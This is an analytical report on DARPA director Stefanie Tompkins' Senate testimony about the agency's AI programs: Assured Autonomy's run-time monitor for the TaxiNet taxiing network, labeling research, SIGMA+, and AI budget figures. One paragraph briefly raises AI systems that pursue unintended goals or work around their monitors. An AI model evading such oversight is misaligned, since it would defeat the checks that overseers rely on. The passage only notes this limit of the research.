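# Stefanie Tompkins' congressional testimony on DARPA's AI investments

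## The hearings and how to read them

Stefanie Tompkins directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, from March 2021 to January 2025. She testified about DARPA's work at two Senate hearings, on 13 April 2021 and 6 April 2022, while Congress was considering the agency's budget for the coming year. For each hearing she submitted a written statement for the record, gave short opening remarks and took questions. Almost everything she told Congress about artificial intelligence is in the written statements, because she said very little about it aloud and senators hardly asked about it.

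Tompkins is a geologist by training who served as an Army intelligence officer and spent about ten years at the defense contractor SAIC. She worked at DARPA as a program manager and office director, left to become vice president for research at the Colorado School of Mines, and then returned to run the agency.

### What DARPA does and how it works

The Pentagon founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its directors have described its purpose in terms of surprise ever since. In 2021, Tompkins told senators that the mission was to prevent strategic surprise. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, Tompkins (2022) described it as creating technological surprise, meaning a sudden military advantage from new technology. She combined the two at the end of that statement, writing that DARPA tries to prevent surprises by adversaries by creating its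 own.

In the transcript of her first hearing, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), Tompkins explained that all of DARPA's funding goes to external partners, including companies and universities, which do the research. DARPA supplies the program managers, who come from industry, academia or government for a limited time and then go back. They choose the problems and decide what to fund. Her favorite example was the messenger-RNA vaccine. DARPA began investing in gene-encoded vaccines in 2011 because individual program managers expected soldiers and the public to need them, and the COVID-19 pandemic came nine years later.

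DARPA's staff is small for an agency with its reputation. When Senator Rick Scott asked for numbers at a 2022 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Tompkins said the agency had just under 200 government employees, plus contractors. She counted about 250 active programs, with some 50 starting each year and about as many ending (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture for Support*, 2022). At that rate, an average program lasts around five years and a fifth of the portfolio turns over annually, so any list of DARPA's AI programs goes out of date quickly.

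Congress has also given DARPA unusual freedom in hiring. At the same hearing, Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), complained that his office, which adapts existing commercial technology for military use, had needed seven months to hire one computer scientist. Tompkins replied that DARPA can typically hire within a week.

She asked the senators to expect failures, saying that if none of the programs in her written statement failed, DARPA was not taking enough risk. That is a reasonable way to run a research agency, but it makes the testimony harder to use, because a program's appearance in a statement shows that DARPA was funding it but is little evidence of whether it would work.

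### From budget request to appropriation

DARPA's funding starts as a budget request from the administration to Congress. The request covers a fiscal year (FY), which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so FY2022 ran from October 2021 to September 2022. Congress then works on the request along two tracks. DARPA lists the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers as the committees that matter to it.

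The Armed Services committees write the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy, grants legal powers and authorizes spending up to stated amounts. The money itself usually comes from a separate defense spending bill, written by the Appropriations committees, which gives the Pentagon the authority to commit funds. Each bill has to pass the House and the Senate in the same form and get the President's signature. If the spending bill is late, as it often is, Congress usually passes a stopgap that continues funding at about the previous year's level.

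The senators' remarks to Tompkins reflected this difference. Mark Kelly, who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee in 2022, wanted recommendations for the coming defense authorization, and Tompkins thanked his subcommittee for DARPA's hiring powers. Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the appropriations subcommittee in 2021, said his committee had supported budget increases for AI, hypersonics and other fields over the previous four years, and he worried that the new administration's overall figures would not keep pace.

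Those overall figures had come out only the week before the 2021 hearing, without the program detail. The program names in Tompkins' later written answers to senators came from the budget documents for FY2021, the year before the one under discussion, according to a footnote. The administration had released its FY2023 request by the 2022 hearing, but Tompkins did not say at either hearing how much DARPA was requesting for AI in the coming year. That number has to come from the budget documents, and it would still be only a request, since Congress can appropriate more or less.

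### The confirmed appearances

| | 13 April 2021 | 6 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Senate Appropriations | Senate Armed Services |
| Subcommittee | Defense | Emerging Threats and Capabilities |
| Budget year | FY2022 | FY2023 |
| Chair | Jon Tester | Mark Kelly |
| Other witnesses | Barbara McQuiston, standing in as under secretary for research and engineering | Heidi Shyu, under secretary of defense for research and engineering; Michael Brown, director of DIU |
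| Duration | 53 minutes | 92 minutes |

McQuiston and Shyu each led the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA, so Tompkins testified alongside her superior at both hearings. Questions about the department as a whole tended to go to the superior. Tompkins took part by video in 2021.

The table may not be complete. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* records a separate hearing on the FY2022 programs where the subject also came up. A closed session with unnamed DARPA representatives was announced at a House hearing in May 2022, and Tompkins may have been among them. She was also still director when the FY2024 and FY2025 requests went to Congress. Whether she testified in public between 2023 and her departure remains unresolved and would need to be checked against the witness lists for those years.

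Tompkins did not testify at the emerging-threats subcommittee's hearing on 21 April 2021, though it might be mistaken for one of hers because it came eight days after her first appearance. The subcommittee heard from the research chiefs of the armed services. The witness list for the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on science and technology, technology maturation, and technology transition* (2021) names her deputy, Peter Highnam, as DARPA's witness.

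### What she wrote and what she said

Both written statements have a section on AI. The 2021 section has eight paragraphs and comes late, after hypersonic missiles, pandemics and prosthetic limbs. In 2022 Tompkins put AI first among the programs and gave it ten paragraphs. Both sections describe AI Next, the multi-year campaign that DARPA announced in 2018, and the "third wave" of AI systems that the agency hoped would adapt to context.

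She mentioned neither of these aloud. In her opening remarks in 2021, she said "artificial intelligence" once, between hypersonics and quantum systems in a closing list of DARPA's work. She dwelt on vaccines. In 2022 she again mentioned AI once, as an aid to new testing methods that run through thousands of possible missions faster than real time. She spent more time on a missile test and on imagined futures, such as soldiers making food, fuel and medicine on the spot from waste.

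The senators' questions did not bring Tompkins back to AI. In 2021 Shelby asked her about hypersonics and about what quantum computing could do for cybersecurity, and Jerry Moran asked about cyber defense. When Tester asked her to name current work with uses beyond the military, she chose 5G networks. Shelby came closest to the subject when he asked how the department would keep its lead while China and Russia advanced in quantum technology and AI. McQuiston answered that question, but discussed only quantum technology.

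A year later, the questions to Tompkins were about university research on hypersonics, the size of her staff, the speed of fielding new equipment, the misuse of genetic data for bioweapons, and the technical workforce. Kelly brought up AI, first as an example of technology that is hard to move from the laboratory to the military and then as a field short of talent. Tompkins answered the first point with figures for DARPA's programs in general and the second by describing a university program in microelectronics.

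The written questions that senators sent her after the 2021 hearing follow the same pattern. They cover pandemics, crop and animal disease, and cyber defense. AI appears in the answers once, among the methods DARPA was using to screen existing drugs against COVID-19.

This does not show that DARPA cared little about AI. Senators pick the questions and have only a few minutes each, and the 2021 session had to finish before a memorial service at eleven o'clock. The gap matters because nobody in either open session asked Tompkins what AI Next had achieved so far or how DARPA decided which of its programs counted as AI. The written claims therefore went untested in those sessions, and are best read as DARPA's own account of its work.

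### Whose words they are

An agency director at a budget hearing speaks for the administration and is there to support its request. In 2021, Shelby asked whether DARPA was getting what it needed for hypersonics, and Tompkins replied that the support was adequate. She gave Moran a similar answer about cyber programs. A director who thought the funding was inadequate would have had strong reasons not to say so in public, so these replies are weak evidence about whether the money was enough.

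Classification also limits what the public hearings reveal. At the Senate Appropriations Committee hearing, Tompkins deferred details of hypersonic defense and some cyber work to a closed setting, and Tester promised Shelby that a classified session would follow. In 2022 Shyu repeatedly offered secret briefings, and Tompkins said that some biological defenses were hard to discuss in that room. None of these deferrals concerned AI, but no one asked Tompkins about DARPA's AI programs, so the public record does not show how much of that work was secret.

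The stenographers also misheard some of the spoken testimony. In the printed 2021 transcript, Tompkins talks about diversifying DARPA's "pro forma base", which is almost certainly "performer base", the agency's term for the people it funds. A program that her written statement calls Open, Programmable, Secure 5G appears as "Open Co-fundable and Secure 5G". Where the written and spoken records overlap, the written one is safer to quote.

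The best evidence that the written statements are agency text is her deputy's statement, submitted eight days after hers. Highnam (2021), in *Defense Innovation and Research*, used the same three-part structure and, for page after page, the same sentences. His AI section matches hers almost word for word, including the program counts, the account of a test aircraft avoiding an obstacle while taxiing, and the misspelling of "pursuing" as "pursing" in a sentence about DARPA's more than 30 programs.

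Someone edited the text between Tompkins' version and Highnam's. Tompkins had written that a scheme to help researchers found companies "delivers an effective counter" to aggressive foreign investors; in Highnam's version it "helps to counter" them. A line about technologies "necessary for the Blackjack constellation", a satellite project, became one about preparing for demonstrations. Both edits slightly weaken the original claims, and the editor made no such changes in the AI section.

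The editor also missed the sentence that opens the last paragraph of Highnam's statement, which begins, exactly as hers does, "Although I have just recently returned to DARPA". Tompkins had been back for about a month, but Highnam had not just returned. NDIA's *Dr. Peter Highnam*, a conference biography from the National Defense Industrial Association, lists him as deputy director from February 2018 and then as acting director. The sentence suggests that the shared text was prepared for Tompkins and reused for her deputy, though the two documents don't show how much of it she wrote herself. Much of it may have been older agency prose with a new first-person ending.

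The statements are still official. Tompkins submitted hers under her own name, and it is good evidence of what DARPA wanted Congress to believe about its AI work in April 2021, but weak evidence of her personal opinions. Highnam's statement is not an independent source for the same claims. The same caution applies to her 2022 statement, in which she reused the paragraph on DARPA's history in AI nearly word for word and changed the closing line to "One year after returning to DARPA". The passages that differ between the two years are more informative, because somebody at the agency had to decide what to change.

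## Third-wave AI and the programs offered as examples

Tompkins divided the history of AI into three waves in both written statements. In the version that the Senate Appropriations Committee printed in 2021, she wrote that DARPA had led the field since the 1960s and had played key roles in the first two waves, the first based on rules and the second on statistical learning. DARPA was now working on a third, "which can be described as contextual adaptation". She did not explain that phrase or name a system from any of the waves.

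Tax software is an example of first-wave AI. Specialists write down the rules and the program applies them, but it can't handle cases the rules don't cover. Second-wave AI includes face recognition. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a face, so engineers feed a program many photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the correct ones.

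A third-wave system is harder to pick. One candidate is FALCON, which Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a DARPA program. FALCON lets a moving vehicle change its control laws, the formulas that turn sensor readings into steering and throttle commands. Aurora demonstrated it on uncrewed boats in difficult conditions. Tompkins did not cite FALCON, and it is an awkward example because it adapts through machine learning, the second wave's method.

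In both statements, Tompkins listed robustness and reliability among the research aims of AI Next, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. She also listed security against people who try to fool or corrupt a system, lower needs for power and data, and new kinds of algorithms, such as those for explainability and commonsense reasoning. An explainable system gives reasons that its user can check. Commonsense reasoning uses everyday knowledge that people don't bother to state, such as that a truck will not fit through a doorway.

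The first aim on the 2021 list was automating the Pentagon's critical business processes, which Tompkins left out a year later. She reported no results on explainability or commonsense reasoning in either statement, although those aims sound most like a break with statistical learning.

### Is "contextual adaptation" testable?

The phrase is too vague to test. A thermostat and a spam filter that updates itself every night both adapt to their context in some sense. A test would have to specify what changes in the system's surroundings, how much new information the system gets about the change, and how well it must perform afterward. Tompkins did not specify these for the third wave as a whole. She also used "contextual reasoning" as if it meant the same thing, though many systems adapt without reasoning.

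An earlier DARPA director, Arati Prabhakar, had been more specific about what a new wave of AI should do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she told an audience in Washington that the best image-analysis systems could outdo people but were sometimes "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". She wanted AI that could explain its limitations, understand causes as well as correlations, and apply what it had learned in one domain to another. Researchers could design experiments to test for each of these abilities.

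But the boundary is blurry in Prabhakar's examples. She said that US aircraft carried a library of radar-jamming profiles but regularly met signals it did not cover, and that building a countermeasure could take years. DARPA was therefore building systems to identify an adversary's radar signal and create a jamming profile on the spot. This sounds like contextual adaptation, but Prabhakar presented it as a new use of existing AI.

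The individual programs are a better place to look for evidence than the "third-wave AI" label, because some of them had measurable targets. Tompkins cited Assured Autonomy as an example in 2021, and SIGMA+ and Learning with Less Labeling in 2022.

### Assured Autonomy

Assured Autonomy was meant to provide continual evidence that a machine with a learned component is safe and works correctly, both while engineers design it and while it operates. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a paper on the program's taxiing work, addresses the problem that current methods cannot verify and certify aircraft systems that include learned components. Engineers can check ordinary flight software line by line against its requirements, but they can't check a neural network this way because its behavior depends on numbers set during training.

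One way around this is to leave the network as it is and have something simpler watch it. The program's test case was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the center line as it taxis. With a monitor added, the system works roughly like this:

1. A camera on the aircraft takes a picture of the taxiway.
2. TaxiNet estimates two numbers from the picture: the aircraft's distance from the center line in meters, and the angle between its heading and that line in degrees.
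3. The monitor checks for signs that the estimate is unreliable.
4. If the check finds nothing wrong, a conventional handwritten controller turns the two numbers into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.
5. If the checks keep failing, the system stops relying on the network and switches to a safe response.

In the third step, the monitor can't measure the error directly because it doesn't have the aircraft's true position either. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one solution for TaxiNet, a rule that links certain patterns of activity inside the network to large errors, defined as more than one meter or more than five degrees. During operation, the monitor checks the network's internal values for these patterns. After a set number of consecutive failed checks, the system enters an abort state.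 Setting that number low causes needless stops, while setting it high lets the aircraft roll further on bad estimates.

The program also looked for failures before moving a real aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team from Berkeley and Boeing varied conditions such as the aircraft's starting position in a flight simulator, then let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 meters of the center line. TaxiNet violated this requirement in some conditions, and retraining the network on synthetic images removed several of the failures.

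Tompkins reported a demonstration in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing, which triggered a safety routine that found a way around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its feed, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also caught anomalies that could have made the learned component behave incorrectly. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's website, describes a related demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform, in which researchers gave the learned component a simulated defect and the monitor intervened.

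These results are real, but they show only that the method can work. Tompkins did not say how many trials were run, how many obstacles were missed or how often the aircraft stopped needlessly. A monitor that stopped the aircraft at every shadow would also fit her account of the camera test. Stopping is also an unusually convenient safe response, since an aircraft can do it on the ground but not in the air.

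Her claim that formal models "provided assurances" about safety needs a similar qualification, because a mathematical guarantee about a model holds for the aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), for example, bases its analysis of TaxiNet on a simplified model in which the aircraft moves in discrete steps.

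The demonstration was also older than Tompkins suggested. She called it "recent" in April 2021, but her text follows almost word for word a DARPA news item from January 2020, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*. She repeated that the program was showing early signs of progress "after 18 months", though it was by then well into its third year.

Two changes made the result look stronger. In the news item, DARPA described tests of taxiing on an airfield and mentioned aircraft carriers as a place where the same abilities would be important. The 2021 statement described tests relevant to taxiing "on an airfield or aircraft carrier deck", which a senator could easily have taken to mean that the researchers had tested both. The statement also left out the caution at the end of the news item, where Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said that important work remained before the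 technologies would be eligible for real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

DARPA's news item also described two tests that Tompkins left out. An Army vehicle followed a planned path around obstacles, using a learned system to distinguish ground from everything else, and an undersea vehicle inspected seafloor infrastructure without a prior map of the area. DARPA reported improvements in both cases but no success rates.

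Several of the taxiing researchers went on to work on collision avoidance in flight, which is harder because the aircraft can't simply stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper by Darren Cofer and colleagues, including these researchers, about a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

### Learning with Less Labeling

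By 2022 the AI section no longer included Assured Autonomy, and Tompkins used Learning with Less Labeling to show how DARPA was advancing AI. The program addressed the cost of labeled data, which consists of examples marked with the right answer. Tompkins wrote that companies had built huge labeled collections, but that models trained on them failed on military and intelligence problems. Military images and recordings are often noisy or damaged, their subjects don't cooperate, and the sensors differ from commercial ones. An analyst with a new kind of sensor may have very few labeled examples and no quick way to get more.

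Tompkins reported that researchers had demonstrated a technique for identifying objects in images that needed 1,000 times less labeled data than conventional machine learning, with "only 10% degradation in accuracy". If the conventional method needs one million labels, this technique would need 1,000, which a small team could produce in a few days. The ultimate goal was a million-fold reduction, which would leave one label in the same example.

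One label cannot give a system an example of each category, even when there are only two, so almost all the knowledge needed to reach the goal would have to come from elsewhere. Tompkins gave a separate target of roughly 100 labeled examples, instead of millions, for adapting an existing system to a new problem. That is a reduction of at least 10,000-fold and a much easier goal to understand.

She also wrote in one place of using a million times fewer images and in another of reducing labeled data a million-fold. These goals differ, because a system that used millions of unlabeled images and then needed only a handful of labels might meet only the second.

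The 10% loss is also ambiguous, because it could mean a tenth of the conventional system's accuracy or ten percentage points. If the conventional system is right 90% of the time, the new system is right 81% of the time on the first reading and 80% on the second. Either way, the share of wrong answers roughly doubles, from 10% to 19% or 20%. From a baseline of 99%, accuracy would fall to about 89%, and there would be around eleven times as many errors. Tompkins did not give the baseline needed to judge whether "only" is the right word.

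She also did not name the benchmark or say whether the "real-world examples" the researchers used included the degraded military imagery that was the reason for the program. The result is best read as promising interim progress on recognizing objects in images. Tompkins herself called it an "early breakthrough" that DARPA was already sharing with prospective military users.

### SIGMA+

Tompkins gave SIGMA+ as her example of applying AI rather than advancing it. The program aimed to alert authorities to a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack on a US city or military base. In 2021, DARPA and the Indianapolis police completed a three-month pilot. Researchers put sensitive chemical and biological sensors in several police vehicles and recorded the substances normally present across a large part of the metropolitan area. They then used algorithms to distinguish chemical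 simulants, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents, from that background.

According to Tompkins, the pilot reduced nuisance alarms by 75%. This is a sensible thing to measure because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm in an ordinary city will be false, and police officers who get false alarms all day will stop paying attention to them.

But the percentage means little without the starting rate, which Tompkins did not give. A cut from 40 false alarms per vehicle per day to 10 would still leave the system close to useless, while a cut from four a month to one might make it practical. She also did not report what share of the chemical simulant releases the sensors detected. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, so a 75% cut is an improvement only if the sensors still detected as many releases. She reported no test with biological simulants, although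 the vehicles carried biological sensors.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from AI. Tompkins explained that knowing a city's natural background makes it possible to customize both the sensors and the algorithms. By that explanation, much of the gain may have come from three months of careful measurement, and another city would need its own survey. She listed testing in other metropolitan regions as one of the next steps.

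### Did statistical learning need a successor?

In 2021 Tompkins wrote that DARPA's programs were "pushing beyond second-wave machine learning techniques". The idea behind the third wave was that statistical learning would run into limits that only a different kind of AI could overcome. That prediction has turned out to be mostly wrong about adaptation.

Developers use statistical learning to train large pretrained models on enormous collections of text and images, mostly without hand-made labels. A user can then describe a new task in a sentence or give a few examples, and the model can often do it without further training. This is a clear case of adaptation to context, and it came from scaling up the second wave's method rather than replacing it.

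Such models have also changed the labeling problem. *DALL* (2026) compared three versions of a tool for labeling data. In the simplest, participants wrote small functions that label many items at once. The second also pointed them to ambiguous or conflicting cases, which raised accuracy. Adding a language model that suggested corrections raised accuracy significantly further and cut the time needed. People still did the labeling, but with less manual effort.

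Human labels are still valuable, though. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, to find videos with a particular kind of problem. Increasing the labeled training data fivefold, from 20% of the full set to all of it, raised the share of these videos the model found from 55.2% to 63.0%, measured at the point where half of the videos it flagged were correct. The share was still rising when the full set was used. The researchers noted that a generative model, which does not depend on large amounts of hand-labeled data in the same way, had a clear cost advantage.

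The same experiment supports the more favorable reading of DARPA's premise, that reliability would remain a problem. Even with all the training data, the model missed more than a third of the videos it was looking for at that setting, and half of its flags were wrong. A moderation team can tolerate errors at this rate, but an aircraft manufacturer could not. The researchers estimated that model labeling could in theory save up to 38.2% of the human labor for this category, which leaves most of the work to people.

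The third wave was a poor forecast of where adaptation would come from, but several of AI Next's research aims are still relevant. A model that takes up new tasks easily still needs an independent check on whether it is right, and that check is harder to design because engineers can no longer list in advance everything the model might be asked to do. TaxiNet was easier to check because it had only two outputs and a requirement stated in meters, while a general-purpose model has no such short list of outputs or measurable requirement.

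### What safety meant in the testimony

When Tompkins wrote about the safety of AI, she meant engineering assurance, which is evidence that a machine with a learned component will do its job without causing an accident. In her 2021 statement, "misbehave" refers to a component that produces bad outputs because of an anomaly. DARPA used similar language on its AI Next web page, where it looked forward to unmanned systems that perform critical missions "safely and with high degrees of autonomy". The page is quoted in AIAA's *Keynote Panel* (2022), a conference program from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

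Both statements end with the hope that the United States will keep its lead in powerful technologies, "in addition to their safe and responsible application". The phrase covers everything DARPA works on, from hypersonic missiles to vaccines, and Tompkins attached no AI policy to it. The 2022 statement no longer mentioned Assured Autonomy, and its only remaining point on AI safety was the general aim of making systems more robust, reliable and secure. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript from that year, she uses the word "safety" only once, in her answer about genetic data.

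Neither statement discusses AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend or that escape human control. Run-time monitoring is somewhat relevant to those problems because a monitor can independently overrule a learned component. But the researchers designed their monitor for a component that makes mistakes. TaxiNet only estimates a distance and an angle and cannot work around its monitor, so its good performance on a taxiway is not evidence about a system that could work around one.

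## What DARPA counted as AI and what it asked to spend

Tompkins's three example programs came from a group of about a hundred. In both written statements, she divided that group into programs that advanced AI itself, such as Learning with Less Labeling, and programs that applied it to other problems, such as SIGMA+. Her other examples of applications were sharing radio spectrum and finding and patching software security flaws.

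### Counting the programs

In the statement the Senate Appropriations Committee printed in 2021, Tompkins counted more than 30 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it "in some capacity". A year later, she raised the first number to more than 39 and repeated the second. About a fifth of DARPA's programs end each year, so which programs were in the second group should have changed considerably. Its size may have stayed the same by chance, or "more than 60" may have been a rough minimum that nobody updated.

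DARPA had about 250 active programs. If none of the 39 programs advancing AI were among the 60 applying it, the total was 99, or roughly 40% of the portfolio. If all 39 were among the 60, the share was 24%. Tompkins introduced the programs applying AI with "in addition", which suggests the groups were separate. But a program can easily do both. Assured Autonomy developed new ways to check learned components and tried them out on an aircraft, and she didn't say which group it was in.

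Tompkins gave a higher figure outside Congress. Within weeks of the 2022 hearing, the defense news site C4ISRNET reported her as saying that almost half of DARPA's 250 programs were developing or using AI in new ways. That would be about 120 programs, some 20 more than the two groups combined. Both statements could be true, since "more than 60" could mean 80. Either way, the count gives a program devoted to AI the same weight as one that uses a little machine learning to clean up sensor data, so it is decent evidence that AI had spread widely through DARPA's work but not of how much effort went into it.

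### AI Exploration

DARPA also funded much smaller AI research projects through AI Exploration. The agency publishes a topic, research teams apply, and the winners get up to $1 million each for 18 months of work. The projects quickly test whether a very risky idea is feasible and whether the area is ready for a larger investment. Tompkins wrote in 2021 that awards came "in as little as 90 days", which describes the best case, but in 2022 she wrote that they came "within 90 days", which sounds more like a limit.

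Between the two statements, the scheme grew from 141 awards on more than 20 topics to 244 awards on more than 37. That is an average of six or seven teams per topic, so DARPA was usually paying several groups to work on the same question at once.

At the maximum of $1 million each, the 244 awards would have cost $244 million. Actual spending was probably lower, because some teams will have received less and DARPA would not yet have fully paid the newest awards, which still had most of their 18 months to run in April 2022. The total also covers several years of awards, so it is hard to compare with a single year's budget. An easier comparison uses the 103 awards added between the statements. At the maximum, spread evenly over 18 months, they would cost about $69 million a year, around a sixth of what DARPA requested for AI in FY2023.

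The only outcome Tompkins reported was that AI Exploration results had led to "at least 2 significant research investments". Two out of 37 topics is about 5%, but some of those topics were too new to have finished. DARPA had opened only about 20 by April 2021, so the rate for completed topics was probably 10% or more. Even a rate that low would be acceptable for a program meant to weed out bad ideas at low cost. But Tompkins didn't name the two investments or give their size, so there is no way to tell whether the program had found anything important.

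### The requests for FY2022 to FY2025

None of the budget figures below comes from testimony. *DOD Budget* (Thomas, 2022), an American Institute of Physics article, is the best source for the FY2022 appropriation and the FY2023 request. C4ISRNET took the FY2023 figure for AI from DARPA's detailed budget plan, which the agency released on 25 April 2022, nearly three weeks after Tompkins testified.

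The later figures come from slides that Tompkins presented at industry briefings. The FY2024 slides are in Shyu's *FY24 President's Budget Request* (2023), and the FY2025 slides are in the Emerging Technologies Institute's *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities* (2024).

| Fiscal year | DARPA's total request | Enacted total | AI in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | $3.86 billion | |
| 2023 | $4.12 billion | | $412 million |
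| 2024 | about $4.3 billion (calculated) | | $322 million |
| 2025 | $4.4 billion | | $310 million |

The FY2024 total is calculated from the Pentagon's $17.8 billion science and technology request, using the 24% share that Tompkins gave for DARPA. Another of her slides from that briefing shows $4.1 billion with no year, which is too low for a 24% share and looks like the previous year's budget. The $4.4 billion for FY2025 also has no year on the slide, but it roughly fits the 25% share she gave for that year's request.

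Budget requests were a poor guide to what Congress would do. For FY2022 the administration proposed cutting the Pentagon's early-stage research by 13%, but Congress raised it by 12%, according to Thomas. DARPA's own budget rose about 10% that year, from $3.50 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that FY2025 was the first full fiscal year the military spent under stopgap funding. The $310 million request for that year is therefore best read as a statement of priorities.

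FY2023 is the most useful year because Tompkins testified about it and the breakdown is fairly full. DARPA asked for $412 million for AI, or 10% of its request. It asked for nearly the same amount for biotechnology ($414 million) and more than twice as much for microelectronics ($883 million). (C4ISRNET also gives the AI figure once as $414 million, probably a mix-up with biotechnology.) According to Thomas, DARPA requested $709 million for a single chip program, the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, which is 1.7 times the figure for all of AI.

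AI came first among the programs in Tompkins' 2022 statement but was roughly tied for second in the budget. A senator who read only the statement could easily have thought AI was DARPA's largest investment.

### What AI Next cost

Both statements describe AI Next as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion without giving the number of years. C4ISRNET reported in 2022 that DARPA had invested about $2 billion through the campaign over the previous four years, an average of about $500 million a year. The $412 million requested for FY2023 was about 18% lower, which fits Tompkins' description of the campaign that spring as successful and close to ending. She explained that DARPA no longer needed "the major top-down push" because AI was in so many of its programs.

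Her written statement to the Senate earlier that month does not hint at this. Its AI section is headed "AI Next" and describes the campaign in the present tense. The trade press had more information about whether the campaign, DARPA's main AI effort, would continue.

DARPA announced the $2 billion for "new and existing programs", so some of it would have gone to AI research even without the campaign, and Tompkins never said how much. The amount reportedly invested is also so close to the amount announced that C4ISRNET may have been repeating the plan. An average of $500 million a year is a reasonable estimate of spending, but it isn't an audited figure and doesn't show how much spending increased.

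### How the definition changes the total

AI programs made up around 40% of DARPA's portfolio by number in 2022, but AI made up only 10% of the request. This is probably because the AI figure leaves out most of the cost of programs that merely apply AI. SIGMA+'s budget, for example, had to cover sensors and fitting them into police cars, and it would be odd to call all of that AI spending. It is also possible, though less likely, that AI programs were unusually cheap. If 99 programs shared $412 million, each got about $4 million a year, while the average across DARPA was about $16 million.

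NITRD, the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies, separates "core" AI, where AI is the main purpose of the research, from "crosscut" AI, where the main purpose is something else. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* puts DARPA's core AI funding in the FY2025 request at $314 million, second only to the National Science Foundation's $494 million. Tompkins gave a figure of $310 million for the same year. The close match suggests she was using a definition very like NITRD's core one.

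Across the agencies in NITRD's count, the FY2025 request included $1.95 billion for core AI and $3.32 billion, or 70% more, with crosscut AI added. The National Institutes of Health requested $309 million for core AI, almost the same as DARPA, but its broader total was $1.12 billion. DARPA's AI total would be about $530 million, or 12% of its request, if its crosscut spending followed the government-wide pattern, and about $1.1 billion, or a quarter of its request, if it followed the pattern at the health institutes. DARPA's true ratio could differ from both, but the uncertainty is clearly larger than any year-to-year change in Tompkins' figures.

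Research on chips and vehicles can be hard to classify as AI or not. Under NITRD's rules, research on chips optimized for neural networks counts as AI, but more general work on brain-inspired computing counts as hardware. DARPA requested $891 million for microelectronics in FY2025. If a tenth of that was for AI chips and had been left out of the AI figure, including it would raise the AI total by 29%.

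NITRD puts research on robots in a separate category, so a self-driving military vehicle would mostly fall outside core AI even though it depends on AI to drive. The Pentagon's own list of critical technologies instead grouped AI with autonomy in a single item, "Trusted AI and Autonomy." Comparing DARPA's AI figure from one list with the Pentagon's from the other therefore means very little.

The Pentagon's methods for sorting its spending were also rough. In Shyu's 2023 slides, program managers estimated that $6.9 billion, or 39%, of the $17.6 billion requested by her office and the agencies under it, including DARPA, went to the critical technologies. A year later, the department used an algorithm, still in beta testing, that assigned 98% of its $17.2 billion science and technology request to the same list. The two totals covered different parts of the budget, and the first included more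 prototyping, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### AI Forward and the April 2024 briefing

As AI Next was ending, Tompkins' slides for 2023 and 2024 listed "AI Forward" among DARPA's portfolios. DARPA began this initiative in 2023 to look for new research directions that could lead to trustworthy AI. Tompkins gave no funding figure for it in either set of slides, so its funding can't be compared with AI Next's.

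DARPA's AI request fell by a quarter from FY2023 to FY2025, before adjusting for inflation. Most of the drop came in FY2024, when the request was 22% below the previous year's. AI's share of DARPA's total request fell from 10% to about 7% over the two years. Microelectronics stayed at about $890 million, while cyber research rose from $184 million in FY2023 to $208 million in FY2024 and $294 million in FY2025, only $16 million less than AI.

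Tompkins' comment about ubiquity suggests that AI work had moved into programs DARPA counted under other headings, rather than that DARPA had lost interest in AI. The categories may also have changed. DARPA's figure for space more than doubled in one year, from $82 million to $200 million, which could reflect either new programs or new bookkeeping. Tompkins labeled the areas on her slides as examples, and the five listed for FY2025 add up to only about half of DARPA's request. DARPA could therefore have spent much more on AI than the AI figure shows, but without a total across all programs, nobody can show that spending outside that figure grew.

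Tompkins' April 2024 slides also give a reason for DARPA not to try to catch up with the commercial laboratories. In a chart comparing industry with the Pentagon, she wrote that industry had massive amounts of data and computing power, while the Pentagon had limited amounts of both. She described industry as profit-driven and competitive, and the Pentagon as purpose-driven and cooperative. She rated the consequences of AI as low for industry and high for the Pentagon.

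The point about resources is convincing, because an agency requesting $310 million for AI in a year could not have afforded to lead in large models. It made sense to look for problems that industry was neglecting. The point about consequences is much too simple, because companies also sell AI for driving cars and reading medical scans, where mistakes can kill people. The useful distinction is between high-stakes and low-stakes applications, and the private sector has plenty of both.

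### AI in DARPA's latest budget

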